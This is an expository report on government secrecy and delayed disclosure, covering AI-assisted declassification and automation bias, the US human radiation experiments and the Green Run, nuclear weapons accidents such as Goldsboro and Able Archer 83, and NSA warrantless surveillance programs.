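A reviewer can err by releasing something dangerous or by withholding something harmless. Agencies fear a dangerous release more, because they can't take a secret back once a foreign government has copied it. Reviewers also have the same reasons for caution as the officials who classify records.

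If State lowered its cutoff for release from 0.1 to 0.05, the program would clear fewer real secrets but flag more harmless cables for people to read. No cutoff would eliminate the risk of releasing a secret. At a 2024 conference that the declassification board described, panelists warned that even "six sigma" accuracy could mean thousands of errors a year. Engineers usually take that term to mean 3.4 errors per million, so thousands of errors would require about a billion decisions a year. At that rate, 450,000 cables would produce one or two errors.

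Software can mislead the people who agencies promise will check its work. *Assessing the Impact of Automated Document Classification Decisions on Human Decision-Making* (Stites, Howell and Baxley, 2023) reports a test of this at Sandia National Laboratories, which works on nuclear weapons. Fourteen people trained in classification read short excerpts about a weapon system, some of which came with a computer's suggested classification. Correct suggestions improved their accuracy. When the computer wrongly suggested "unclassified" for a secret passage and explained why, they detected 25% fewer secrets than without help. A wrong suggestion without an explanation had no significant effect.

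In a second experiment, seven classifiers who read whole documents were more confident when they accepted a wrong "unclassified" suggestion than when they correctly rejected one. Both groups were small, but the results raise a concern about designs like ARLIS's, which show reviewers the reasons for a suggestion.

### How well do current AI models do?

Public tests from 2025 and 2026 show that small language models miss too much to be used alone. For *Artificial Intelligence for Derivative Security Classification*, a September 2025 report, Gelbard and Hamilton trained models at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory to identify the original classification level of documents the government had since released. The best model found just over 70% of the Top Secret documents. They warned that they had little training data and that the human labels were uncertain.

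*To Redact, or not to Redact?* (Larooij and Graus, May 2026) tested two models on 4,502 sentences from Clinton White House papers. The models had to find the 1,291 sentences that reveal internal deliberation, which agencies may withhold under FOIA's Exemption 5. Larooij and Graus chose Qwen3.5 9B because it is small enough to run on an agency's own computer, and agencies often can't send unreviewed files to an outside company. With the best instructions for finding these sentences, it caught 80% of them and missed about 260. It also flagged about 870 sentences that didn't qualify, nearly half of everything it flagged. The other model, Google's inexpensive Gemini 2.5 Flash, did about as well.

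Neither test used a frontier model (one of the most capable available), so the results probably understate what the best AI could do by late 2026. But even a model that reads better could make the wrong decision, because the right one may depend on facts outside the document, such as whether an informant is still alive or whether the government has already released the same information. An agency could give a model some of those facts. But outsiders can't check the model's accuracy on current secrets, because the agency would have to show them the secrets.

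### When harmless releases add up

A program that scores each document separately can't detect when records that look harmless on their own reveal a secret together, which is known as the aggregation problem. Suppose one cable records that an American diplomat met an unnamed informant on March 4. If an expense claim shows that he had lunch that day near the trade ministry, and a visitor log shows that only one ministry official was out that afternoon, the three records together identify the informant. People can't check every combination either, because the 450,000 cables that State's program had reviewed by June 2024 contain about 101 billion possible pairs.

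AI makes the problem worse because it can also help outsiders infer secrets by combining records. One panelist at the 2024 conference had heard that people were using AI to fill in the gaps in redacted documents. Josh Wallin, a defense researcher at the Center for a New American Security, told DefenseScoop that a faster system could speed up this kind of leak. But officials could cite the same risk to withhold almost anything, since any page might supply the missing information. The risk justifies secrecy much better when a reviewer can name the other records and the secret they would reveal. Software could help by searching public records for them before a release.

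### Will marking tools create more secrets?

The oversight office recommends software that fills in classification labels when someone writes a classified email. The software should reduce missing markings and wrong dates, and a good version might show the writer that a paragraph can stay unclassified. But it would make classifying easier, and people in a hurry may accept whatever level it suggests.

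The software's usefulness depends heavily on the classification guide it follows. In the invented case of the leaking missile tank, the guide classified all "results of fuel tests" as Secret for ten years. Software that followed that rule would mark every mention of the town's well Secret, faster and more consistently than people did. But if the general corrected the guide, the software could find the old documents and flag them for correction, which people rarely have time to do.

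Nobody seems to have measured which effect is larger. The Pentagon could compare the share of documents marked secret before and after its ACME trial, but it would first have to collect reliable data, and the government stopped publishing its own counts after 2017.

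## When did the public learn of the human radiation experiments?

The old records in agency vaults included reports on experiments that exposed people to radiation, often without their knowledge. In January 1994 President Clinton appointed fourteen private citizens to the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments (ACHRE) to investigate, and ordered agencies to show them any relevant document, secret or not. The committee identified nearly 4,000 federally sponsored experiments between 1944 and 1974, according to ACHRE's *Executive Summary and Guide to Final Report* (1995). In the same period the government deliberately released radioactive material into the environment several hundred times for research.

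Most of the experiments probably hurt nobody. Doctors typically gave an adult a tiny amount of a radioactive substance and tracked it through the body, as they still do. But some researchers gave children radioactive iodine that offered them no medical benefit. ACHRE estimated that these studies put about 500 people at more than minimal risk and would cause about 1.3 extra cases of thyroid cancer among them. In several other studies, patients died soon after receiving large doses, and ACHRE couldn't tell whether the radiation had hastened their deaths. Only fragmentary records survive for most of the experiments.

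The worst harm that ACHRE described came from an observational study of uranium miners. Government scientists monitored the miners as they breathed radon, a radioactive gas, at levels already known to be dangerous. The government didn't require mine owners to ventilate the mines and didn't adequately warn the miners, and at least several hundred of them died of lung cancer.

### The plutonium injections

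In August 1944 a vial burst at the Los Alamos laboratory, where scientists were designing the atomic bomb, and the chemist Don Mastick swallowed some plutonium. The laboratory's health director, Louis Hempelmann, pumped Mastick's stomach but couldn't measure how much plutonium remained in his body. Doctors already knew that radium, which also settles in bone, had given factory workers bone cancer, and hundreds of people would soon be handling plutonium.

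The doctors wanted to estimate the plutonium in a worker's body from the amount in his urine and feces. To do that, they needed someone who had received a known dose. A worker who excreted as much plutonium as that patient, the same number of days after an accident, had probably absorbed about the same dose.

In March 1945 Hempelmann proposed injecting a hospital patient with one to ten micrograms of plutonium. Ten micrograms was ten times the limit Los Alamos adopted that spring for plutonium in a worker's body. By 1947 doctors had injected 18 patients: eleven at the University of Rochester, three at the University of Chicago, three at the University of California and one at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. The Chicago patients, who all seem to have been terminally ill, got the highest doses.

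Nobody appears to have felt ill from the injections. The danger was cancer ten or twenty years later, and the doctors tried to limit this risk by choosing people who were already dying or chronically ill. But the Oak Ridge patient was an apparently healthy man in his early fifties, and a few of the Rochester patients were still alive more than twenty years later. ACHRE could not determine whether the plutonium had physically harmed anyone.

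There is very little evidence that the patients consented. In 1974 investigators from the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the civilian agency that had taken over the bomb program in 1947, examined 16 of the 18 patients' charts. The other two had been lost or destroyed. According to ACHRE, only one chart contained any record of consent, and that patient was the only one injected after the AEC began requiring such a record. A Chicago investigator recalled telling patients that the injection was "not necessarily" for their benefit, which was misleading because it had no chance of helping them. ACHRE found no sign that any of the Rochester patients knew.

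ACHRE judged the injections unethical, even after considering that doctors in the 1940s often experimented on patients without asking and that the results still help protect nuclear workers. It saw no reason why the doctors couldn't have asked for volunteers.

### The Green Run

After the first Soviet nuclear test in 1949, the US Air Force wanted to find Soviet plutonium factories by detecting the gases they gave off. It needed a cloud of gas to practice on, and staff at the AEC's plutonium plant at Hanford, in Washington State, agreed to make one.

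Hanford dissolved used uranium fuel to extract the plutonium. It normally let the fuel cool for 90 to 100 days first, so that iodine-131, a radioactive substance that collects in the thyroid gland, could decay. Half of the iodine-131 decays every eight days. For the test on December 3, 1949, Hanford used "green" fuel that had cooled for only 16 days, so it contained roughly a thousand times as much iodine-131 as usual. The operators also did not use the scrubbers that normally removed about 90% of the iodine from the exhaust.

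The smokestack released about 8,000 curies of iodine-131. Counting other substances, the release totaled almost 28,000 curies of radioactivity, according to GAO's *Nuclear Health and Safety* (1993), a fact sheet by the investigative arm of Congress. The planners had wanted weather that would dilute the gas before it reached the ground, but the cloud hung over the area for several days. Radioactivity on plants briefly reached up to 400 times the level officials would permit permanently. Hanford's manager, Herbert Parker, called the risk "negligible" but reported that his safety staff would resist another release.

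The Green Run exposed about 30,000 people. ACHRE estimated that it would cause 0.04 fatal cancers, or roughly a 4% chance of one death in the whole group. The National Park Service blames the test for long-term health problems among local residents, which is hard to reconcile with ACHRE's estimate. Hanford's ordinary operations were a much bigger source of exposure, releasing nearly 685,000 curies of iodine-131 between 1944 and 1947, more than 80 times as much as the Green Run. Nearby residents didn't know about those releases either.

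The planners were also lucky. In 1949 they didn't know that people take in most of their radioactive iodine through milk from cows that have grazed on contaminated grass, so they couldn't have worked out the risk to children.

### Why officials kept the secrets

In December 1946 Hymer Friedell, an Army doctor on the bomb project, recommended declassifying a report on two of the plutonium patients. He thought it revealed nothing that the classification guide protected. Two months later an AEC declassification officer disagreed, warning that the report would have "a very poor effect on the public" and could expose the government to "a devastating lawsuit". According to ACHRE, the AEC kept the report secret for reasons of public relations and legal liability.

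The AEC soon made this a general policy. On April 17, 1947, Colonel O. G. Haywood told H. A. Fidler, an AEC official at Oak Ridge, not to release any document on experiments with humans if it might have an "adverse effect on public opinion or result in legal suits", and to classify such documents Secret. A transcription by the blogger Valtin (2012) shows that Haywood also wanted three documents, already submitted for declassification, raised from Restricted to Secret. According to ACHRE, Fidler noted in May that the policy covered only experiments in which someone had deliberately put material into a person's body.

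That year the AEC's general manager, Carroll Wilson, wrote letters setting two conditions for future experiments on patients. Doctors had to expect some benefit to the patient and get the patient's informed consent in writing. The AEC then used these conditions, which were meant to protect patients, to decide which old experiments it could declassify. The plutonium injections given before Wilson's letters met neither condition, so the AEC kept them secret.

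The AEC's insurance branch later formally took part in declassification to limit the agency's liability, according to Mark Goodman, who studied the radioactive releases for ACHRE. Executive orders have limited classification to national security since 1951, but officials reportedly still cited public relations in the early 1970s as a reason to withhold details of the injections. Obama's order explicitly forbids using classification to avoid embarrassment.

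### Security or reputation?

ACHRE accepted that some of the secrecy was legitimate. If the Soviet Union had learned the purpose of the Green Run, it could have found ways to hide its factories. But the government could have kept a test's purpose and methods secret and still warned people that it might put them at risk. It did this with many atomic bomb tests, warning the public of the hazard without revealing the bomb's design. ACHRE said it wasn't equipped to judge whether a warning about the Green Run would have been safe.

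Officials sometimes kept information secret to protect both security and reputation. In 1954 Parker warned that Hanford might have to close parts of the Columbia River to fishing because of contamination. Officials worried about the public's reaction, and also that outsiders could use the contamination figures to calculate the plant's plutonium output. They published no figures and no warning for many years.

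The case for secrecy was weaker in Utah, where the Army scattered about 13,000 curies of radioactive tantalum in 65 tests of radiological weapons between 1949 and 1952. The Army's Chemical Corps proposed announcing the tests, partly because uranium prospectors with Geiger counters might discover them, but defense officials refused. Goodman finds no sign of a national security motive. ACHRE was more cautious, because it had not found records of the decisions and thought officials might have had other reasons.

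### Experiments that were never classified

Classification explains only part of the delay. ACHRE found that since about 1950 the government has very rarely classified the existence of radiation research on people. Scientific journals published much of the work, and the AEC openly advertised its program to supply radioactive materials for medical research.

The public still heard little about these experiments. Few people outside medicine read the journals, which did not name the patients, and patients whose doctors had told them nothing had no reason to look. Officials also asked researchers not to share some unclassified information with the press. The AEC at times denied that it sponsored experiments on humans. Better classification rules would have done little for these patients, who needed doctors to ask for their consent.

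### How the news came out

In 1950 Wright Langham of Los Alamos and the Rochester doctors wrote the main scientific report on the plutonium injections. The AEC classified it and limited its circulation. In 1971, at the urging of the researcher Patricia Durbin, officials downgraded it to "Official Use Only", which meant someone who asked for it might get it.

In 1973 an AEC laboratory examined three surviving patients to study the long-term effects of the injections, without telling them the real purpose. AEC officials told one patient's doctor and the relatives of dead patients that the study concerned past medical treatment. The AEC investigated the following year and confirmed that the survivors had not given proper consent to the follow-up. ACHRE dates the first public information about the injections to the 1970s, but that information reached few people.

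The Green Run became public in 1986 through two old reports by Hanford's safety staff. That October Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat who chaired the House Subcommittee on Energy Conservation and Power, sent the energy secretary his staff's findings on 31 experiments involving about 695 people, including the 18 plutonium patients. The subcommittee published the findings, which drew on the Energy Department's own documents, as *American Nuclear Guinea Pigs* (1986), but most of the country ignored them.

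Eileen Welsome, a reporter at the Albuquerque Tribune, had meanwhile come across a footnote about the plutonium experiment. She spent six years trying to identify the patients, since the AEC's documents referred to them only by number. In November 1993 the Tribune published her 44-page series about five of them. The paper sold only 40,800 copies a day and couldn't make the story national news by itself, according to the American Journalism Review. Three weeks later, Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary acknowledged the experiments and promised to declassify her department's records. Reporters across the country then took up the story.

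The same 18 patients attracted much more attention in 1993 than in 1986, partly because Welsome had named some of them and described their families. The Cold War had also ended, which made old nuclear secrets harder to defend. But O'Leary's response was probably the most important difference. In early 1987 her department had rejected the Markey report, which left the press with a dispute between a congressman and an agency. In 1993 the head of that agency agreed with its critics and called for compensation. These changes came at about the same time, so nobody can measure their separate effects. Still, three weeks passed between Welsome's series and O'Leary's statement, which suggests that good reporting wasn't enough to draw that attention.

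Clinton appointed ACHRE within weeks. In December 1994 the committee released documents that included Haywood's 1947 memo, according to Deseret News' *Fear of suits bad publicity fueled secrecy* (1994). It published its final report in October 1995. The committee's charter had named 13 deliberate releases of radiation, and the agencies' searches found hundreds more. Most were tests of bomb parts at Los Alamos. The laboratory's newsletter had mentioned those tests in 1963, but the laboratory made no concerted effort to inform the neighboring Pueblo communities until 1994.

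| | First public information | Official confirmation | Main records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium injections (from 1945) | 1970s, at least 25 years later | 1986 by the House subcommittee (41 years) or 1993 by O'Leary (48 years) | 1994–95, about 50 years later |
| Green Run (1949) | 1986, 37 years later | 1986, 37 years later | In stages to about 1995, some 45 years later |

### What disclosure could still do

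When Clinton accepted ACHRE's report on October 3, 1995, he spoke of the need to "make our apologies, and take action". He ordered agencies to review their rules for research on people and announced a national bioethics commission, according to the American Institute of Physics. ACHRE had found that the government could still conduct human research in secret and sometimes waive consent, and it recommended requiring informed consent for all classified experiments.

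The main protections for research subjects predate the revelations of 1993. The government's health department adopted comprehensive rules in 1974, and other agencies had done the same by 1991.

ACHRE recommended compensation when officials had hidden an experiment to avoid embarrassment or lawsuits and so kept people from seeking redress. It also recommended compensation for people injured by experiments that offered no medical benefit. Physics Today reported that only about 30 people in three studies qualified. Relatives could receive the money for subjects who had died, as many had. At least two of the three Chicago patients died within a year of their injections, and by 1973 the AEC's researchers were following only three survivors.

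Disclosure also came too late to prevent any exposure. A warning about the Green Run would have had to reach Hanford's neighbors within days, while they could still stay indoors or change what they ate. By 1986 the iodine had been gone for more than 36 years. The surviving plutonium patients could have benefited from a later warning, because a doctor who knew about the injection in the 1950s could have watched for bone cancer. The uranium miners could have gained the most, since a warning in any year might have led them to leave the mines or demand ventilation.

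The delay also made the government's later reassurances harder to believe. In 1994 Tom Bailie, who farmed near Hanford, showed ACHRE a map of what he called a "death mile", where he said every family had thyroid disease, cancer or handicapped children. Federally funded scientists were then studying whether radioactive iodine from Hanford had caused thyroid disease. ACHRE doubted that people like Bailie would believe the results, however good the study was.

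## When did the public learn how close nuclear weapons accidents came to disaster?

When an American plane carrying nuclear weapons crashed on land, the news often spread the same day. How close the weapons had come to exploding usually stayed secret much longer, so the accident and its severity have separate delays in disclosure.

### The crash at Goldsboro

On January 24, 1961, the right wing of a B-52 bomber failed near Goldsboro, North Carolina. The plane was on airborne alert, a program that kept armed bombers in the air around the clock in case of a Soviet attack. It broke up, killing three of its eight crew members, and two hydrogen bombs, each with the force of about four million tons of TNT, fell out. The crash made headlines at once, but the Air Force said there was no danger of a nuclear explosion, according to the History.com article *Document Reveals 1961 Nuclear Close Call Over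 North Carolina*.

Each bomb in the 1961 Goldsboro accident could explode only after a series of steps, most of which would normally happen only in an attack. Within weeks, engineers at the Sandia weapons laboratory worked out which steps had occurred. Their findings appear in the National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014) and in a later Sandia review.

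As the plane tore apart, it pulled out the first bomb's safety pins, which the crew would have removed in an attack. As the bomb fell, its generator supplied power, switches that sense air pressure operated, the parachute opened, a timer ran and the batteries came on. When the bomb hit the ground, another switch sent the signal to fire, but the ready/safe switch blocked it. Only a 28-volt current from the plane was supposed to turn the ready/safe switch, and the crew had not sent one.

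The second bomb's parachute didn't open, so its timer never started the high-voltage battery the bomb needed to explode. The impact turned the indicator on its ready/safe switch to "armed" but also damaged the switch's contacts. The National Security Archive first said this bomb had come closer to exploding than the other, but corrected itself after hearing from Eric Schlosser, the journalist who wrote *Command and Control*, a history of nuclear weapons accidents. Part of the bomb, containing uranium, is still in the ground.

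The public could read an outline of this in 1962, when the physicist Ralph Lapp published *Kill and Overkill*. According to ibiblio's *Brush with Catastrophe?*, he wrote that each bomb had six safety mechanisms and that the fall had set off five of them. In January 1963, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara privately told other officials that "the slightest margin of chance" had averted a nuclear explosion. But in 1966 the military was still telling the public that an accidental nuclear explosion was "essentially impossible", as quoted in *One in a Million, Given the Accident* by the Sandia engineer Jason Weaver.

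In 1969 Parker Jones, who supervised nuclear weapons safety at Sandia, reviewed a popular account of the crash. He corrected several errors, including an exaggerated figure for the bombs' power, and wrote that three of the four safety mechanisms had failed. He still concluded that one "simple, dynamo-technology, low voltage switch" had prevented a major catastrophe.

Jones's memo stayed secret until Schlosser obtained it under FOIA, and The Guardian published it in September 2013, 52 years after the crash. Officials had marked it Formerly Restricted Data, so the 25-year rule did not apply. Two former officials had already supported Lapp's account. Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, said in 1981 that he had seen a classified document confirming it. In 1983 McNamara said publicly that the bomb had gone through all but one of the six or seven steps to detonation, according to Connecticut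 Public's *Document Sheds New Light On The Time The U.S. Almost Nuked Itself* (2013). People who followed the subject had therefore known for decades that the bomb nearly detonated, but the memo let them check this against the judgment of the government's own expert.

### How close was it?

*The final switch* (Wellerstein, 2013) describes an internal Sandia film in which an engineer notes that people could say the bomb had worked exactly as designed, or that only one switch had prevented a nuclear explosion. Both descriptions are accurate, but neither shows how easily the crash could have turned the last switch too.

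Jones thought it credible that a short circuit could have done so as the plane broke up. The engineers in the film knew of more than 30 incidents in which someone or something had accidentally operated the same kind of switch. Weaver adds that some bombers had flown with the switch already armed because of shorted wires or human error. If the Goldsboro plane had been one of them, the first bomb would probably have exploded.

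Michael Maggelet, who co-wrote a book based on declassified accident records, thinks there was no danger. He argues in *Goldsboro 19 Steps Away from Detonation* (2013) that two further safety switches held on the first bomb. He accepts that there were about three dozen arming incidents, but points out that other devices, such as timers and pressure switches, kept those bombs from being ready to fire. That is less reassuring about Goldsboro, where the fall had already operated the timer and the pressure switches.

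The records also support Jones on the number of switches. Two Sandia reports from February 1961, which the government released in fuller form in 2021, credit the ready/safe switch with preventing the explosion, according to the National Security Archive. They describe the first bomb as otherwise going through its normal arming sequence. But nobody can calculate the chance that a wire would have touched the wrong contact in midair, so "one switch away" doesn't give the probability of an explosion.

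### The bomb lost near Japan

Accidents at sea were easier to hide. On December 5, 1965, a jet carrying a one-megaton hydrogen bomb rolled off an elevator on the aircraft carrier USS *Ticonderoga* and sank in the Pacific with its pilot. The Pentagon disclosed the loss in 1981 in a short entry that placed it "more than 500 miles from land". The Japanese government said this was the first it had heard of the accident.

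In May 1989 Newsweek reported that the bomb was near Okinawa, and Greenpeace released records showing the ship had been much closer to land than 500 miles. The Pentagon then acknowledged that the bomb lay 80 miles from the nearest Japanese island, according to Deseret News' *1965 N-bomb on Pacific floor poses no danger, U.S. says*. A spokesman said the State Department had later corrected the distance to 500 miles "from the Asian mainland". He denied a cover-up but admitted that the 1981 report was incomplete. The loss had stayed secret for about 15 years, and the bomb's location for more than 23.

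The United States told Japan that water pressure had damaged the bomb and radioactive material had leaked out, but that the material had settled on the seabed and was harmless. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Lost H-Bomb Leaked Radioactivity but Is Harmless, U.S. Tells Japan*, the United States did not say whether the *Ticonderoga* had been taking the bomb to a Japanese port, which would have violated an agreement between the two countries. The location was therefore more likely kept vague to avoid diplomatic trouble than to protect a secret about the bomb's design.

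### Thirty-two accidents or a thousand?

The *Ticonderoga* entry was one of 32 accident summaries in a list that the Pentagon compiled after a missile explosion it couldn't hide. In September 1980, a repairman dropped a wrench socket in a Titan II silo near Damascus, Arkansas, puncturing a fuel tank. The missile exploded about eight hours later, killing one man and throwing the warhead 600 feet. Unredacted's *Document Friday* (2013) identifies this explosion as the reason for the list, although the Air Force had already released 26 of the summaries in 1977.

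The Center for Defense Information's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Accidents* (1981) reprinted the list with critical comments. The Goldsboro entry did not indicate that any safety device had failed. The Pentagon wrote only "Details remain classified" about a 1968 accident in the Atlantic. It also withheld the locations of most overseas accidents for diplomatic reasons. The exceptions were Palomares in Spain and Thule in Greenland, where bomber crashes in 1966 and 1968 had scattered radioactive material.

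Schlosser later used FOIA to obtain much longer internal records:

| Record | Period | What it counts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon's public list | 1950–1980 | Accidents | 32 |
| Internal Pentagon list | July 1957–March 1967 | Accidents and incidents | About 1,000 |
| Study ordered by Sandia, 1970 | 1950–March 1968 | Weapons involved in "significant" incidents and accidents | At least 1,200 |

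Much of the difference comes from definitions. The Pentagon counted an event as an accident if it involved an unauthorized launch that could start a war, the explosion or burning of a weapon, radioactive contamination, the loss or theft of a weapon, or a hazard to the public. Lesser mishaps were "incidents". For example, the Pentagon's accident list omitted a 1966 mishap in which a warhead fell eight feet aboard a Navy ship and was dented.

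But some events left off the public list were serious. Nextgov's *Q&A* (2013) describes smoke pouring from a warhead on a Nike missile after a short circuit, and another warhead that blew off a Jupiter missile when corrosion set off explosive bolts. In January 1961, days before the Goldsboro crash, burning fuel engulfed a hydrogen bomb under a fighter plane at Lakenheath in England. Firefighters put out the flames before the bomb's conventional explosives could detonate. In *Interview with Eric Schlosser* (Drollette, 2023), Schlosser said the United States and Britain denied that the accident had happened.

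Schlosser also said that 16 of the 32 listed accidents could not have caused a nuclear explosion, in some cases because the bomb had no nuclear core. Neither list shows how often an accident came close to causing one, because the list of 32 also omits some dangerous events and the list of 1,000 includes many trivial ones.

### False alarms and the 1983 war scare

A mistaken warning could also lead someone to launch nuclear weapons on purpose. On November 9, 1979, computers at the North American air defense command in Colorado showed a large Soviet missile attack because data from an exercise had entered the live warning system. Satellites and radars detected no missiles, and officers dismissed the warning within minutes, but fighter planes had already taken off. Newspapers reported the false alarm within days.

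The danger was much harder to see in November 1983, when NATO held Able Archer 83, an exercise that rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons. Soviet forces and their allies responded by moving nuclear weapons out of storage by helicopter and stopping all flights except intelligence missions, apparently to keep as many planes as possible ready for combat. Leonard Perroots, an American general in charge of Air Force intelligence in Europe, saw signs of the alert but decided not to raise the alert level of Western forces.

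In 1984 American intelligence agencies concluded that Soviet leaders had not seen a real danger of war. The version of their estimate that the State Department requested for NATO allies did not mention Able Archer, although the allies had taken part in it. Perroots was still worried when he retired in 1989. He wrote a classified letter that led the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board to investigate, according to the National Security Archive's *Able Archer War Scare "Potentially Disastrous"*.

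The board's 1990 report concluded that the exercise might have put relations with the Soviet Union "on a hair trigger". It called Perroots's decision "fortuitous, if ill-informed", because nobody had told him how anxious Soviet leaders might be. The journalist Don Oberdorfer revealed in 1991 that the report existed. The National Security Archive requested it in 2004 and received it in October 2015, after an appeal to ISCAP (Jones, Blanton and Harper, 2015, *The 1983 War Scare Declassified and For Real*). The release came about 32 years after the exercise and 24 years after the Soviet Union dissolved.

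Historians disagree about how dangerous the exercise was. In *The War Scare That Wasn't*, Miles (2020) argues that a Soviet project to detect preparations for a Western attack was far from operational in 1983, and that the Soviet Union and its allies watched Able Archer calmly. The board had access to all the American intelligence files and interviewed more than 75 American and British officials, but it had to infer what Soviet leaders thought from what their forces did.

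The two accounts may be partly compatible. Soviet commanders could have put some forces on alert as a precaution even if the country's leaders didn't expect an attack. Intercepted Soviet communications might help settle the question, but the government blacked out almost all of that material in the 2015 release.

### The engineers who knew

Engineers at Sandia understood the risk of an accidental explosion before Goldsboro. Older bombs had a separate nuclear core that crews inserted shortly before use, and an accident couldn't set off a nuclear explosion until then. In the late 1950s the military began deploying weapons with the core sealed inside. A 1959 Sandia study concluded that weapons ready for immediate use could never be absolutely safe and called safety "a matter of playing percentages". It recommended that the Pentagon report all accidents and incidents to the Atomic Energy Commission.

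Bob Peurifoy and Bill Stevens, who had been Sandia's two leading safety engineers, had never seen the list of about 1,000 events until Schlosser showed it to them, and they hadn't heard of many of the events. The Pentagon had considered some of the incidents too minor to report to Sandia's safety officials. Classification alone doesn't explain why the two men hadn't heard of them, because both worked with nuclear secrets.

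In 1968 the Pentagon set a standard under which an accident should have no more than a one-in-a-million chance of causing a nuclear explosion. Sandia's engineers then tested parts in fires and crashes, and found that circuit boards could melt and short-circuit and that impacts could force switches closed. They designed a system that put the detonators and other critical parts behind barriers. A special switch let the arming signal through, but blocked it if damage made the switch fail.

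Adding the new system to existing weapons was much slower. In 1974 Glenn Fowler, a Sandia vice president, wrote to the government that it needed to retire or modify seven types of weapon carried by aircraft. According to Stevens's 2001 history, officials responded with "mostly delaying actions". When Sandia's staff showed them burned parts from the tests, some got so angry that their comments "defied reason". In 1979 the Defense Department accepted in principle recommendations on the most urgent weapons, but some of those weapons were still a concern years later.

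The military had reasons besides pride to hesitate to add safety switches. Each switch was another part that could fail and turn a weapon into a dud in wartime, and changing thousands of weapons was expensive. No accident had ever caused a nuclear explosion, so officials could also argue that the existing designs worked.

### Would publicity have brought faster fixes?

The history of the short-range attack missile, which B-52s carried on alert, suggests that earlier disclosure would have brought earlier safety changes. Senior officials at the Pentagon and the Energy Department had avoided questions about the missile's safety. Around 1989 Senator John Glenn took an interest, the directors of the weapons laboratories testified to Congress, and The Washington Post exposed the problem. By the end of 1990, Defense Secretary Dick Cheney had permanently banned loading the missile on alert bombers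 in peacetime. But the Cold War was also ending, which made the missile easier to give up.

Publicity also seems to have helped end the airborne alert program. The program continued for seven years after Goldsboro, although officials knew how close that accident had come to disaster. It ended in 1968, right after the Thule crash, which drew worldwide attention and a protest from Denmark. The Pentagon later cited the accidents at Palomares and Thule as one reason for ending it, along with its cost and the growing number of missiles that could do the same job.

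Some fixes didn't need public pressure. In February 1961 Sandia's engineers urged the military to speed up a change already under way, the removal of the kind of cord that had pulled out the bombs' safety pins at Goldsboro. Publicity without official confirmation may not have been enough, since airborne alert continued for about six years after Lapp's book. Earlier confirmation would probably have helped most with the slow, expensive changes that the military resisted.

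There was a good case for keeping the designs secret. Someone who had stolen a bomb could use a wiring diagram to get around its safety devices, and an enemy might learn how to disable other weapons. Stevens himself worried in 1961 that the military's manuals contained too much information that could help saboteurs, and he recommended giving them to fewer people. But officials could have admitted that three of four safety mechanisms had failed without explaining how to defeat the fourth.

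Officials also feared the public's reaction. The 1959 Sandia study warned that a nuclear accident could lead to a "disastrous curtailment of military readiness". People living under the flight path of armed bombers might reasonably have wanted less readiness if they had known the risk, so the warning was an argument for keeping them out of the decision.

Stevens wanted many weapons specialists to read his history, so he prepared a shorter version with the lowest possible restriction. The Energy Department raised its classification anyway. The National Security Archive requested the history in March 2014 and published a redacted copy in November 2022. Much of the section on Goldsboro was still blacked out, although the department had released detailed reports on the same accident the year before.

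## When did the public learn of the NSA's warrantless surveillance?

The National Security Agency (NSA) collected Americans' communications without individual warrants for much of the period from 1952 to 2013. People can't see an agency copying their telegrams or phone records the way they can see the wreckage of a crashed bomber. The public learned of one program, which began under the Army in 1945, after 30 years. Newspapers exposed later programs four or five years after they began, but the government did not confirm one of them until almost twelve years after it began.

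### Telegrams and watch lists

In August 1945 Army codebreakers asked the three main American telegraph companies for copies of international telegrams. The companies' lawyers doubted that this was legal, and in 1947 Defense Secretary James Forrestal assured executives that the government would not prosecute them. The NSA took over the program, SHAMROCK, after President Truman created the agency in 1952. By the early 1970s its analysts were reviewing about 150,000 telegrams a month, according to *National Security Agency Surveillance Affecting Americans*, part of the final report of the Senate's Church Committee.

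The NSA also kept watch lists of Americans and searched the messages it intercepted for their names. FAS's *NSA Surveillance and the Failure of Intelligence Oversight* dates this program, MINARET, from 1960 to 1973. The lists grew after October 1967, when the Army asked whether foreigners were influencing protests in the United States. Between 1967 and 1973 they held about 1,650 American names, including 450 on a list of suspected drug traffickers. The NSA's director, Lew Allen, gave these figures in testimony recorded in the Church Committee's *Intelligence Activities*, and said the lists had helped prevent a major terrorist act.

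The committee discovered SHAMROCK almost by accident. According to an NSA history, the Department of Defense's *Time of Investigations Part 1*, the committee had planned to investigate only the CIA, but its staff found references to the program during a document search. Snider, one of the committee's lawyers, describes in *Recollections of the Church Committee's Investigation of NSA* how hard it was to question an agency that had never answered to Congress. In July 1975 James Bamford, a Navy reservist who had worked at an NSA listening post, told the committee that the agency was still monitoring Americans in late 1974. In The Intercept (2014), Bamford described his decision to come forward.

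The Pentagon ended SHAMROCK in May 1975, and newspapers reported on it that summer. Allen discussed the watch lists in public in October, and in November Church disclosed the telegram program over the Ford administration's objections. The names on the lists took much longer to come out. In 2013 the government's classification appeals panel, ISCAP, released a passage from an NSA history showing that the agency had watched Martin Luther King, Muhammad Ali and Church himself.

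Congress responded in 1978 by passing the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA). Under the law, the government generally had to show a new secret court that someone in the United States was probably working for a foreign power before wiretapping them for intelligence purposes.

### The program of October 2001

On October 4, 2001, three weeks after the September 11 attacks, President George W. Bush authorized the NSA to bypass the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court. Under this program, called STELLARWIND, the NSA intercepted international calls and emails when it suspected that one party had links to al-Qaeda. It also collected bulk records of who had phoned whom, when and for how long, and similar records of internet messages.

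The New York Times learned of the wiretapping in 2004. Officials argued that publishing the story would warn terrorists, and the paper held it for about a year. It published the story on December 16, 2005, and Bush confirmed the wiretapping the next day, but not the bulk collection.

USA Today reported the phone records program in May 2006. The government wouldn't confirm it, and the paper later said it couldn't establish that two of the companies it named had contracts to supply the records. The main claim was right, but readers had no way to check it.

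That same month, the surveillance court secretly approved the phone records program under Section 215 of the PATRIOT Act, a public law passed in 2001. Section 215 let the FBI obtain business records "relevant to" a terrorism investigation. Government lawyers argued that everyone's phone records were relevant, because nobody could tell in advance which calls would lead to a suspect. The court accepted this argument and kept renewing its approval for seven years.

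Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, gave a large collection of secret documents to journalists. On June 5, 2013, The Guardian published one of them, a court order telling Verizon to hand over its customers' call records every day. James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, confirmed the program the following day. The order was part of a program covering all the major phone companies, according to the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which sued to end it.

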